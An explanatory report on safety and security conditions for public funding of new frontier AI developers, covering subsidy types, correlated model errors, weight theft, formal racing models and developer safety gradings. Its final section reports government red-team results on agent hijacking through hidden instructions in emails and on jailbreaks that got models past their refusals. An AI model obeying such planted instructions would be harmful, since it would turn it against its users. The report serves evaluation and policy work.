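# Safety and Security Conditions on Public Support for New Frontier AI Developers

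## Why governments fund new AI developers, and what a safety condition is

Governments help companies develop artificial intelligence by paying grants, lending computing time, buying shares, leasing land, cutting taxes and signing purchase contracts. A safety condition is a safety or security requirement that a company must meet to obtain or keep such support. Suppose a ministry plans to give a start-up a million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour). The ministry could require only a progress report, or it could also require the start-up to guard the finished model against theft and let outsiders test it for dangerous abilities before release. These two safety conditions would take money and staff time that the start-up would rather spend on the model.

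The UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups* sets a ceiling of one million GPU hours per start-up. By comparison, a consortium under SK Telecom trained the Korean language model A.X K1 with government backing, using between 1,024 and 1,536 chips for about 73 days, according to the project index in *The Rise of Sovereign AI* from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. That is between 1.8 and 2.7 million GPU hours, so the British ceiling would cover between a third and a little over half of the run on similar chips. Frontier developers, the organisations that train general-purpose AI at or near the most capable level of their time, have far more computing power. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an article from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's data centres at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly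 used for comparison. With every chip running, OpenAI would use a million GPU hours in about 35 minutes. A new entrant, meaning a developer that is trying to reach the frontier but is not yet an established leader, would need many times the grant, or a good deal of private money as well.

### Forms of support and who receives them

A grant is money that the recipient does not repay, and most AI grants pay for research. US federal agencies made 22,364 AI-related grants between 2013 and 2024, with a median of $304,000, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The National Science Foundation and the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the National Institutes of Health, together supplied about four fifths of the 2024 total. A purchase contract pays for something the state wants to use itself. The Department of Defense accounted for 74 percent of US spending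 on AI contracts and similar agreements in 2024, so the typical recipient is a firm that sells to the military.

Governments provide computing time either as direct access to a public supercomputer or as compute vouchers, public credits that pay part of a developer's bill for computing power. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, found that most existing schemes mainly serve researchers. Vouchers, such as those in India's national AI programme, are better suited to small companies, but they risk "simply subsidising incumbent companies" that sell the computing power. The study recommends that governments explore conditions on access to keep private firms from capturing the value of public investment, rather than to prevent theft or accidents.

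Equity investment, in which the state buys shares, usually goes to young companies; the British fund invests £1 million to £10 million at a time. Land goes to data centre builders, which tend to be large companies. Tax relief goes to any firm that meets a legal test. It is worth most to firms with big investments and taxable profits, so a start-up that is still losing money may get little from it.

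### The case for one more developer

Governments fund new AI developers in large part to reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. Governments outside the United States can lose access through export controls, diplomatic disputes or supply chain disruptions, and Stanford HAI lists all three among the reasons states give for building capacity at home. CNAS adds defence, local jobs, and models that reflect a country's own language and norms.

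Concentration of power is another concern. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* examines whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in every area. Its best guess, which is very uncertain, is that merging would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

Another argument for more developers is that they could reduce correlated failure, in which many AI systems show the same flaw at once because they share methods, data or origins. If a company runs several AI agents on one underlying model, a single hostile prompt or unusual case can make them all fail at once. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that their agreement then looks like confirmation. Models from separate developers ought to fail on different occasions,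 so that one catches what another misses.

The evidence for that hope is mixed. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. But the more accurate two models were, the more similar their errors were, even across companies and architectures.

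Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring with real résumés. Each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. With twenty firms, about a fifth of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been independent, the share would have been about 0.3 percent.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula that shows why extra models help less and less. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and isolated the part of each decision that the gap between price and true value did not explain. If these leftover parts have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between models, the average over N models has a variance of

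(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks only the part of the variance that is divided by N, so the variance cannot fall below the remaining part, ρσ². In the study's data, a single model's variance was 0.021 and this floor was 0.010. With those values, going from three models to six lowers the variance from about 0.0137 to 0.0118. More capable pairs of models were more correlated, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. But the study covered only 21 pairs and one trading task, so it could easily have missed a modest provider effect like the one Kim and colleagues found.

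*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting, where the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some answers may have leaked into the training data, which makes the figure less reliable. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that the number of providers may overstate how diverse a group of models really is.

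None of these studies measured accidents with advanced AI, so they apply only by analogy. Still, they weaken the case for funding another company to reduce correlated failure, especially if that company builds on someone else's model, as many do. Of the 25 government-backed model projects in the CNAS index that disclose what they built on, 14 used Meta's Llama. A ministry paying for diversity would need to ask about a recipient's starting model, training data and methods.

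The argument from dependence is stronger, because a second supplier is useful when the first withdraws, even if both make the same mistakes. But a second supplier reduces dependence only partly, because Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks.

### What another developer puts at risk

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, stored as files. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards. Each additional developer with a capable model therefore adds another set of weights worth stealing. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* counts this in favour of a single project, which would have a smaller attack surface.

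A thief needs only one copy of a model and will go where security is poorest. The weak link is the developer whose poor safety or security determines the risk for everyone, and it could plausibly be a start-up that spends its whole budget on training. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) raises the possibility that no private company can secure very powerful AI. If that is right, a voucher and a written demand for better security will not make a small company secure.

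Besides the risk of theft, a new developer may train or release an unsafe model through its own mistakes. The number of developers may also matter in itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a formal model of racing in which total risk rises as more laboratories join, at least in the cases the paper calibrates.

Developers and outside testers run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model can give serious help with harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. For instance, a tester might have the model try to break into a practice network and see how far it gets. The results mean little unless someone has decided beforehand how to respond to them. Developers set out those decisions in a safety framework, a written policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The framework might commit the developer to protect the model's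 weights more strongly once the model can do a certain kind of hacking, or to hold back release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarized by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), recommends layering such evaluations with other measures, including incident reporting.

A ministry should choose which of these conditions to require based on what the recipient plans to do with its model. The consortium behind A.X K1 published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. For such a project, protection against theft matters only until release. Evaluation before release matters more, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

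### How a condition differs from a law

A law applies to everyone in its scope, including developers that turn down public money. For example, California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

A safety condition binds only those who accept the support. Stanford HAI describes a US executive order of January 2025 that directed federal departments to lease government land for frontier data centres, with requirements on clean energy, cybersecurity and labour practices. A company that disliked those terms could build on private land if it had the money.

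Conditions are still attractive because a ministry can often write them without new legislation and fit them to one recipient. Governments can also use funding conditions to discourage regulation. A US order of December 2025, for example, raises the possibility of withholding federal funds from states whose AI laws the administration considers too burdensome.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is an early statement of the case for attaching safety terms to subsidised computing. It mainly explains why computing power gives governments leverage over AI. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, their capacity is easy to measure, a few companies make the chips, and the owner can shut a user out, which is much harder to do with data or a published algorithm. The paper also discusses using this leverage to give computing time to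 academics and non-profit groups that cannot afford market prices.

In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues say they expect the overwhelming majority of such recipients to use the computing time well, but add that poorly supervised science funding in other fields has paid for unjustifiably risky or unethical research. They conclude that subsidised computing for less-resourced actors must "still be subject to oversight and other forms of governance". They do not say what the oversight should consist of or who should carry it out. They had mostly researchers in mind, and the case for oversight seems, if anything, stronger for a commercial start-up under pressure from investors.

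### Public money beside private money

How much a government can ask of a developer depends on how badly the developer needs its support, and at the frontier public money is small compared with private investment. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion of US federal spending on AI grants, contracts and similar agreements from 2013 to 2024. Private investment in the United States was fourteen times as much, $285.9 billion, in 2025 alone. European governments committed about $3.7 billion in contracts from 2013 to 2024, including $1.6 billion in the United Kingdom, but that figure excludes grants and often records a contract's maximum value rather than what the government spent.

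Ownership of computing hardware has shifted in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that the private share of AI computing capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Public clusters kept growing, by a factor of 1.8 a year, but private ones grew by a factor of 2.7.

These totals understate the government's role in some places. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government guidance funds, which invest public money in companies, put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Outside China and the United States, ten countries account for roughly 90 percent of the government-backed investment that CNAS has tracked, with the United Arab Emirates and Japan far ahead. Most other countries have disclosed a few hundred million dollars or less. The totals also combine announced funding with money already spent.

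A safety condition is unlikely to influence a company that can raise billions privately. It may well influence a start-up or university group that cannot otherwise get a thousand chips for a month, because without accepting the ministry's terms, they may be unable to do the training run. National averages don't show this difference. The condition's influence depends on the size of the award relative to the recipient's other options, which a ministry can estimate before it negotiates.

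A state that runs its own supercomputer can also cut off a recipient that breaks its commitments, but if a company owns the chips, the state has to rely on its contract. Investments that governments outside the United States supported or facilitated made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, according to Epoch AI, but companies appear to own most of the resulting hardware.

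## When subsidising another developer raises or lowers overall risk

A sixth developer gives thieves another set of model weights to steal, but it may also give users an alternative when the other five share a flaw. Simple arithmetic with hypothetical figures illustrates both effects.

### Theft and shared flaws in numbers

Suppose each of five developers has a 2 percent chance per year of having its model weights stolen, and the thefts are independent. The probability that all five keep their weights secure for a year is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4 percent, so there is a 9.6 percent chance that at least one has them stolen. Adding a sixth developer with the same 2 percent risk raises this chance to 11.4 percent. If the sixth has a 10 percent risk instead, the chance rises to 18.6 percent, almost double the original 9.6 percent, even though the first five are as secure as before.

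Better security at the new entrant limits this increase but cannot turn it into a reduction. Halving the entrant's risk from 10 to 5 percent brings the total down to 14.1 percent, and perfect security would only bring it back to 9.6 percent. These calculations treat every theft as equally harmful, but a thief who copies a model two years behind the frontier gains much less than one who copies the best model. A ministry can therefore reasonably accept weaker protection for a model that is unlikely to be dangerous.

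An extra developer can reduce the risk from shared flaws. Suppose a hospital keeps a second AI system in reserve, so that patients are in danger only if the same flaw disables both. Each lineage, meaning a family of models with a common origin, has a 10 percent chance of having the flaw. The chance that both systems fail is 10 percent if they come from the same lineage, but 1 percent (0.1 × 0.1) if they come from two independent lineages.

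Correlation quickly erodes that benefit. If the correlation between the two lineages' flaws is ρ, the probability that both have the flaw is

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

At ρ = 0.5, the risk is 5.5 percent. Forecasting data cannot establish whether safety flaws are as strongly correlated as the forecasting errors in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, but if they were, the second lineage would reduce the risk only from 10 percent to about 8 percent.

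The benefit also shrinks with each lineage added. Five independent lineages would all have the flaw one time in 100,000, and six would all have it one time in a million, so the sixth reduces the risk very little. But if the first five all inherited their flaws from the same source, they count as one lineage, and a truly separate sixth would cut the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent. Even then, diversity helps only where one system can replace another, and not where a single stolen or unsafe model is enough to cause the disaster.

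### How cheaper computing power affects safety

So far each developer's level of safety has been fixed, but a subsidy changes how the recipient and its rivals spend their resources. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model of this response. Developers race to build an advanced AI system. Each one buys computing power and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which helps it avoid a disaster. If X_p is the computing power spent on performance and X_s the computing power spent on safety, then

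performance: p = B · X_p^β

safety: s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β measure how strongly the results respond to more computing power. With an exponent of 0.5, a developer needs four times as much computing power to double its performance. θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. If θ is 0, extra performance has no effect on safety, and if θ is 1, doubling performance halves s. θ could be negative in a market where customers reject unsafe products, as they might with self-driving cars.

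The quantity s is a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster. If s = 9, the odds are nine to one, which is a probability of 90 percent.

A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of everyone's total performance. If one developer has a performance of 3 and its only rival has 1, the first has a three-in-four chance of winning. The winner receives a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody receives it and every developer loses d. Each developer chooses the spending that gives it the best result, given what the others do.

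Jensen and colleagues consider two ways developers' risks could combine. Either every developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins the race, or only the winner can. Suppose that a leader is 90 percent safe and has an 80 percent chance of winning, while a laggard is 50 percent safe and has a 20 percent chance. If either can cause a disaster, the chance of avoiding one is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 percent. If only the winner can, it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82 percent. The first, more pessimistic assumption fits theft and laboratory accidents better, because these can happen to a company that is losing the race, while the second fits a danger that comes only from the first very powerful system.

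To see what cheaper computing power does, substitute the performance equation into the safety equation:

s = (A / B^θ) · X_s^α · X_p^(−θβ)

Now suppose that the developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c. Safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). If c is greater than 1, safety falls when θβ is greater than α, or in other words when

θ > α/β

This derivation assumes that developers keep dividing their computing power in the same proportions when its price changes, but they might not. Jensen and colleagues therefore calculated how identical developers would respond. They found the same threshold for both ways of combining risk, and above it, cheaper computing power makes everyone less safe.

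With α = β = 0.5, the threshold is 1. If θ is 1.5, doubling all inputs multiplies s by 2^(−0.25), or 0.84, and a developer that was 90 percent safe becomes 88.3 percent safe. If θ is 0.5, doubling all inputs multiplies s by 1.19, and the same developer becomes 91.5 percent safe. Each change is less than two percentage points, but it applies to every developer that receives the cheaper computing power.

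Nobody can yet say with confidence which side of the threshold real developers are on. Jensen and colleagues consider a significant trade-off between safety and performance the more likely case. But they also cite evidence against it from experiments by Bai and colleagues, in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they got larger. The threshold also depends on α. Much of what protects model weights is staff, access controls and secure buildings, which extra GPU hours do not provide. If α is only 0.25 for that kind of work and β is still 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.5. Subsidised computing time would then be more likely to reduce safety.

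### Which developer to subsidise

Governments usually subsidise particular companies rather than lowering the price for everyone. Jensen and colleagues compared two developers, one twice as productive as the other at improving performance, and halved the price of computing power for one or both.

When the trade-off between safety and performance was strong, subsidising the laggard was worse for safety than subsidising the leader. Subsidising the laggard narrows the gap, which gives both developers more reason to cut corners on safety. Subsidising the leader widens the gap and gives it more room to spend on safety. When the trade-off was strongest, subsidising neither developer was safest. When the trade-off was weak and either developer could cause a disaster, it was better to subsidise the laggard, because a leader that pulled further ahead would push the laggard into neglecting safety.

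A new entrant is normally behind its competitors, so these results suggest that programmes to help small companies catch up can raise overall risk. Whether a particular programme does so depends on θ.

As a subsidy makes one developer's computing power cheaper, overall safety may fall at first, but if the subsidy is large enough, safety eventually rises towards certainty. Rivals can then no longer compete, so the recipient can win easily and spend its cheap computing power on safety. This result holds only if the prize for winning is fixed. If greater performance is valuable even without competition, the recipient still has a reason to neglect safety.

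This finding is of little practical use to most governments. A subsidy that large drives out the other developers, which defeats the purpose of a programme meant to reduce dependence on a few companies. It would also be extremely expensive. The British fund's largest award of computing time is far too small to discourage the leading companies. The model also does not show that a moderate subsidy would reliably improve safety.

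Subsidising a careful developer instead can also backfire. Jensen and colleagues first define a careful developer as one that believes safety is expensive to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy, subsidising the careful developer is safer. If their beliefs are closer together, subsidising the less careful one can be safer. When either developer can cause a disaster, even a very large difference in beliefs does not guarantee that subsidising the careful one is safer.

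Jensen and colleagues also try another definition, in which a careful developer is one that expects to lose more from a disaster. Under many of the parameter values tested, subsidising the less careful company was again better. A subsidy to the careful company pushes its reckless rival to cut corners to keep up. If the reckless company gets the money instead, it has less need to cut corners, and the careful one is unlikely to abandon its safety work in response. This applies only to companies competing for the prize. Jensen and colleagues note that an organisation that cared only about safety would behave differently.

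These claims are weaker than mathematical theorems. The game is too complicated to solve by hand, so Jensen and colleagues solved it by computer for selected parameter values and accepted a claim if it held for all of them. A claim could still fail for an untested combination of values. The model also gives no value to diversity, because a second developer never catches the first one's mistakes or replaces it when it fails. Developers also cannot enter or leave the race, so the model describes a subsidy to an existing competitor better than one that creates a new competitor.

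### What happens when the number of developers grows

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) directly examines the effect of the number of competitors. In its model, each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 to 1, which is subtracted from its capability to give its score. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is that team's safety level. When μ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners. Teams also have a level of enmity e, which ranges from 0, where they do not mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

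Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e to it. The reduction also adds ε/n to the risk of disaster, because the team has a one in n chance of being the winner. The expected gain equals the added risk when s = μ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). When μ is at least en, every team chooses full safety and the probability is zero. When μ is below en, adding teams makes each team less careful.

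This is more complicated when teams know only their own capability. Low-capability teams then take the most risk, but adding teams to the race makes it less likely that a low-capability team wins. The table applies the formulas with e = 0.5.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability, μ = 1 | Each team knows only its own, μ = 1 | Each team knows only its own, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 55.6% | 4.7% |
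| 3 | 33.3% | 62.5% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 72.2% | 4.0% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 75.5% | 6.4% |

In the model, five teams are slightly safer than two when skill matters a great deal. But adding a sixth team raises the risk again, so a ministry can't rely much on this exception. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which leaves out the risk of theft from a losing team.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race was safest when no team knew its own capability or any other team's. This matters for whether a ministry should publish the results of dangerous-capability evaluations, since competitors would learn from them how close they are to each other. Later work by Emery-Xu and others, which Jensen and colleagues cite, found that revealing capabilities publicly reduces risk unless the race is highly rivalrous, so the models do not settle whether a ministry should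 publish.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a race in which each laboratory has its own computing power, so a new one adds to the total. The model is calibrated to a scenario in which three racing laboratories have a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance is 53 percent with two laboratories and 81 percent with four or five. These figures depend on an assumed scenario, so the direction of the change matters more than the exact percentages.

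The increase comes from each laboratory's reluctance to slow down, since delaying reduces its chance of winning while most of the safety benefit goes to others. With two laboratories, each accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 5.0 percentage points. The threshold rises to 8.3 points with three laboratories and 10.6 with four.

That calculation holds the industry's total hazard at a given speed constant as laboratories join. The paper also tests a version in which each laboratory adds its own fixed hazard. In that version, laboratories may spend a smaller share of their computing power on research as their number grows from one to five, but total risk still rises in every case tested.

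A subsidy might instead divide existing resources among more companies, for instance when a country has a fixed number of chips to allocate. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, explains that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, since each can then do more safety work as well as develop faster.

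Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, which is nearly the opposite of funding many small entrants. However, the economists see merit in a publicly supported developer that puts safety ahead of speed, partly because it could encourage private competitors to be more cautious. In their model, a new developer could therefore lower overall risk, but it would need different priorities from its competitors.

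Diversity may also weaken companies' temptation to release systems too soon. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that must decide whether to release a system immediately or test it first. Releasing early wins customers, and this advantage is worth most when both systems turn out to be safe. Similar systems are more likely to both be safe, so similarity makes early release more tempting. Choi and colleagues argue for limiting both the first-mover advantage and the similarity between systems.

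Their argument supports funding a developer that uses its own methods, even when a second system would not catch the first one's errors. But they assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after release, which is impossible once it has published the weights. In their model, similarity can instead lead too few firms to enter, because a firm may wait for its rival to release a system and learn from the result.

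### Paying for safety instead of computing power

Jensen has continued this work with Trager and Emery-Xu. He summarises it in *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* and offers the full paper on request. They compare an ordinary computing subsidy, which developers may use as they like, with three alternatives: subsidising only safety research, subsidising only developers that certify they will reach a required level of safety, and penalising developers that fall short of that level. All three promote safety better than the ordinary subsidy. Certification and penalties can be much more effective than a subsidy for safety research, both in the safety they achieve and in what they cost.

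A subsidy for safety research may end up advancing capability. A developer that already planned to spend 100,000 GPU hours on safety could use a grant for that work and move its own 100,000 hours to performance. Even an honest recipient may advance capability because, as Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, safety research is difficult to distinguish from capability research and can itself improve capability. For example, better methods for making a model follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful.

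Certification avoids some of this difficulty because it depends on the level of safety the developer will reach, regardless of how it labels its spending. An independent auditor examines the developer's plans and certifies them if they meet the safety threshold. The developer then receives a subsidy on all its spending.

This differs from choosing a developer that already looks safe, because the subsidy can change the developer's behaviour. Suppose a start-up is 95 percent safe and uses 900 units of computing power for performance and 100 for safety. With the earlier values of α = β = 0.5 and θ = 1.5, doubling both amounts would reduce its safety to about 94.1 percent. A ministry that checked only the start-up's record would approve the subsidy and end up with a less safe developer.

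If the ministry requires 95 percent safety after the award, the start-up has to spend about 267 of its 2,000 units on safety and 1,733 on performance, which raises the safety share from 10 percent to a little over 13. In this example, its performance would be only about 2 percent lower than if it had doubled its spending on both, but the real loss depends on parameters that nobody has measured well. The ministry would also need an auditor who could estimate the final level of safety, which is much harder for a new AI system than it is in the equations.

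The condition also prevents a careful company from becoming careless after it receives the money. Jensen adds that it avoids another problem with choosing companies that look safe: the companies left out respond to the subsidy by taking more risks. The condition seems likely to prevent this only if the offer is open to those companies too. A rival that cannot qualify, or does not need the money, still faces a better-funded competitor.

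A safety requirement can fail if it applies to the wrong company. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) models one company that builds a base model and another that adapts it. In that setting, a badly designed minimum requirement on safety investment can lower overall safety, because the first company does less and relies on the work the rules require of the second. Many government-backed projects adapt a foreign model, so a ministry that sets terms only for its own recipient could run into this problem, and it may have little leverage over the original developer.

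Penalties can also make developers safer. Every developer might prefer a race in which all are careful, but each gains by cutting corners if the others are careful. A penalty large enough to remove that gain makes it reasonable for all of them to be careful. Jensen notes that developers may prefer a severe penalty if nothing milder would restrain their competitors.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) compares punishment with reward in more detail. Its incentives come from the competing developers, although Jensen and colleagues describe it as a study of government taxes and subsidies. A safe developer can slow an unsafe rival, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to cooperate, or speed up another safe developer by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action slows the developer that takes it.

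The effect of a subsidy on overall risk depends on how dangerous unsafe development is. Suppose a developer works 1.5 times as fast if it ignores safety. If ignoring safety causes a disaster more than 78 percent of the time, developers choose safety without further encouragement. Between 33 and 78 percent, the group would be better off with safe development, but competition pushes developers towards unsafe work. Below 33 percent, fast and unsafe development is better for everyone by the model's measure.

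In the middle risk range, punishment usually reduced unsafe behaviour at least as well as reward did, and it could work even when it slowed the punisher as much as the offender. Reward outperformed it only when the recipient gained considerably more speed than the giver lost. But strong punishment, unlike reward, also suppressed unsafe development in the low-risk range, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. They conclude that rewards are the safer choice when the level of risk is unclear, and that penalties may be better when it is clearly high.

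Their case for tolerating unsafe development is weak for frontier AI because, in the model, a disaster destroys the gains of the developer that took the risk but does not harm the public. If outsiders bear most of the damage, a risk well below 33 percent could justify intervention. The comparison also does not show how large a grant or fine should be.

A safety condition binds only the recipient, so its effect also depends on how rivals respond. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* examines what happens when one laboratory commits to slower research and the others can adjust their own speeds. If all the laboratories start at the same speed and one slows slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times what each laboratory would be worth without it, where N is the number of laboratories. The prize must be more than 3 times that value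 with three laboratories, and more than 15 times with five. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up.

A safety requirement loses some of its effect even when it covers every laboratory. In the paper's model, raising every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent. The laboratories also increase their research share from 50 to 75 percent, leaving nothing for customers, and this faster race cancels part of the gain. The model probably overstates this shift to research because it gives laboratories no reward for serving customers during the race. A ministry can require a similar safety share from a start-up it funds, but the leading companies that set the pace of the race would have no reason to do the same.

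## Whether new developers are less safe and secure than established ones

The theft risks in the previous section were hypothetical. Evidence on real companies comes mainly from experts who grade what developers publish and laboratories that test their models. Most of it puts newer developers behind the leaders, but it covers safety much better than security.

### What the gradings compare

Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. Reviewers gave letter grades in the areas they knew and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the grades on the American university scale, where an A is 4.0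 and an F is 0. The table shows the overall scores, three of the six areas and which companies answered the survey.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | Yes |
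| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | No |

Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral, all founded in 2023, took the last three places, with an average score of 0.48 against 2.32 for the top three. That fits the idea that newcomers are weaker, but Anthropic, which came first, was founded in 2021, two years after the Beijing company Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, part of one of China's largest technology groups, scored no better than Z.ai. All nine companies are much bigger than a typical start-up applying for a million GPU hours, so the index is only an indirect guide to how such a start-up would behave.

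The gap between leaders and followers is narrower in current harms, which gives more weight to how models behave, than in risk assessment. Risk assessment covers the tests that a company runs or lets outsiders run, and there Google DeepMind got a C+ and Z.ai an F. Current harms includes four sets of benchmark results (scores on standard test questions), and there Google DeepMind got a C and Z.ai a C-, ahead of Meta. Current harms also covers privacy, past incidents and military work, so it isn't a pure measure of model behaviour.

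The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more evidence they can credit, and taking part is one of the indicators. A company can also lose credit for disagreeing about policy, because another indicator is whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

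Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral makes open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. Its objection is partly reasonable for indicators such as preventing users from training away a model's safeguards, which is very hard once the weights are public. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published a full safety framework.

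SaferAI, a French non-profit, has graded only the companies' written frameworks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes its method, which used 65 criteria and a scale from 0 percent for a measure the framework does not mention to 100 percent for exemplary practice. In July 2025, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. xAI, the newcomer, was thus only two points behind Google DeepMind, although the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who also looked at practice, later rated them far apart. A ministry that asks only for a written framework may not learn much about the company.

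### What model tests show

CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a government body that tests advanced models. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. One set of tests measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than agents running on the leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

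CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. With the jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

These differences are large, but CAISI, which measured them, has a stake in the result. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and it is also the American industry's main point of contact in government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI". This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but CAISI chose its subjects because they were Chinese, not because they were new. The DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai models in its published comparisons also have open weights, so nobody can tell from these tests alone how much of the gap comes from the developers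 being new.

A later test produced a smaller gap. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model ran as an agent in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks, and none succeeded. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

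GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were less consistent. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that had no openly malicious purpose and asked it to develop working exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

CAISI ran the American models with the filters their developers apply for public use, and the Chinese models without extra filters, as a company that downloaded the weights would probably run them. This is a fair test of what a user can get from each product, but it favours the American companies if it is used to judge how much care each developer took in training.

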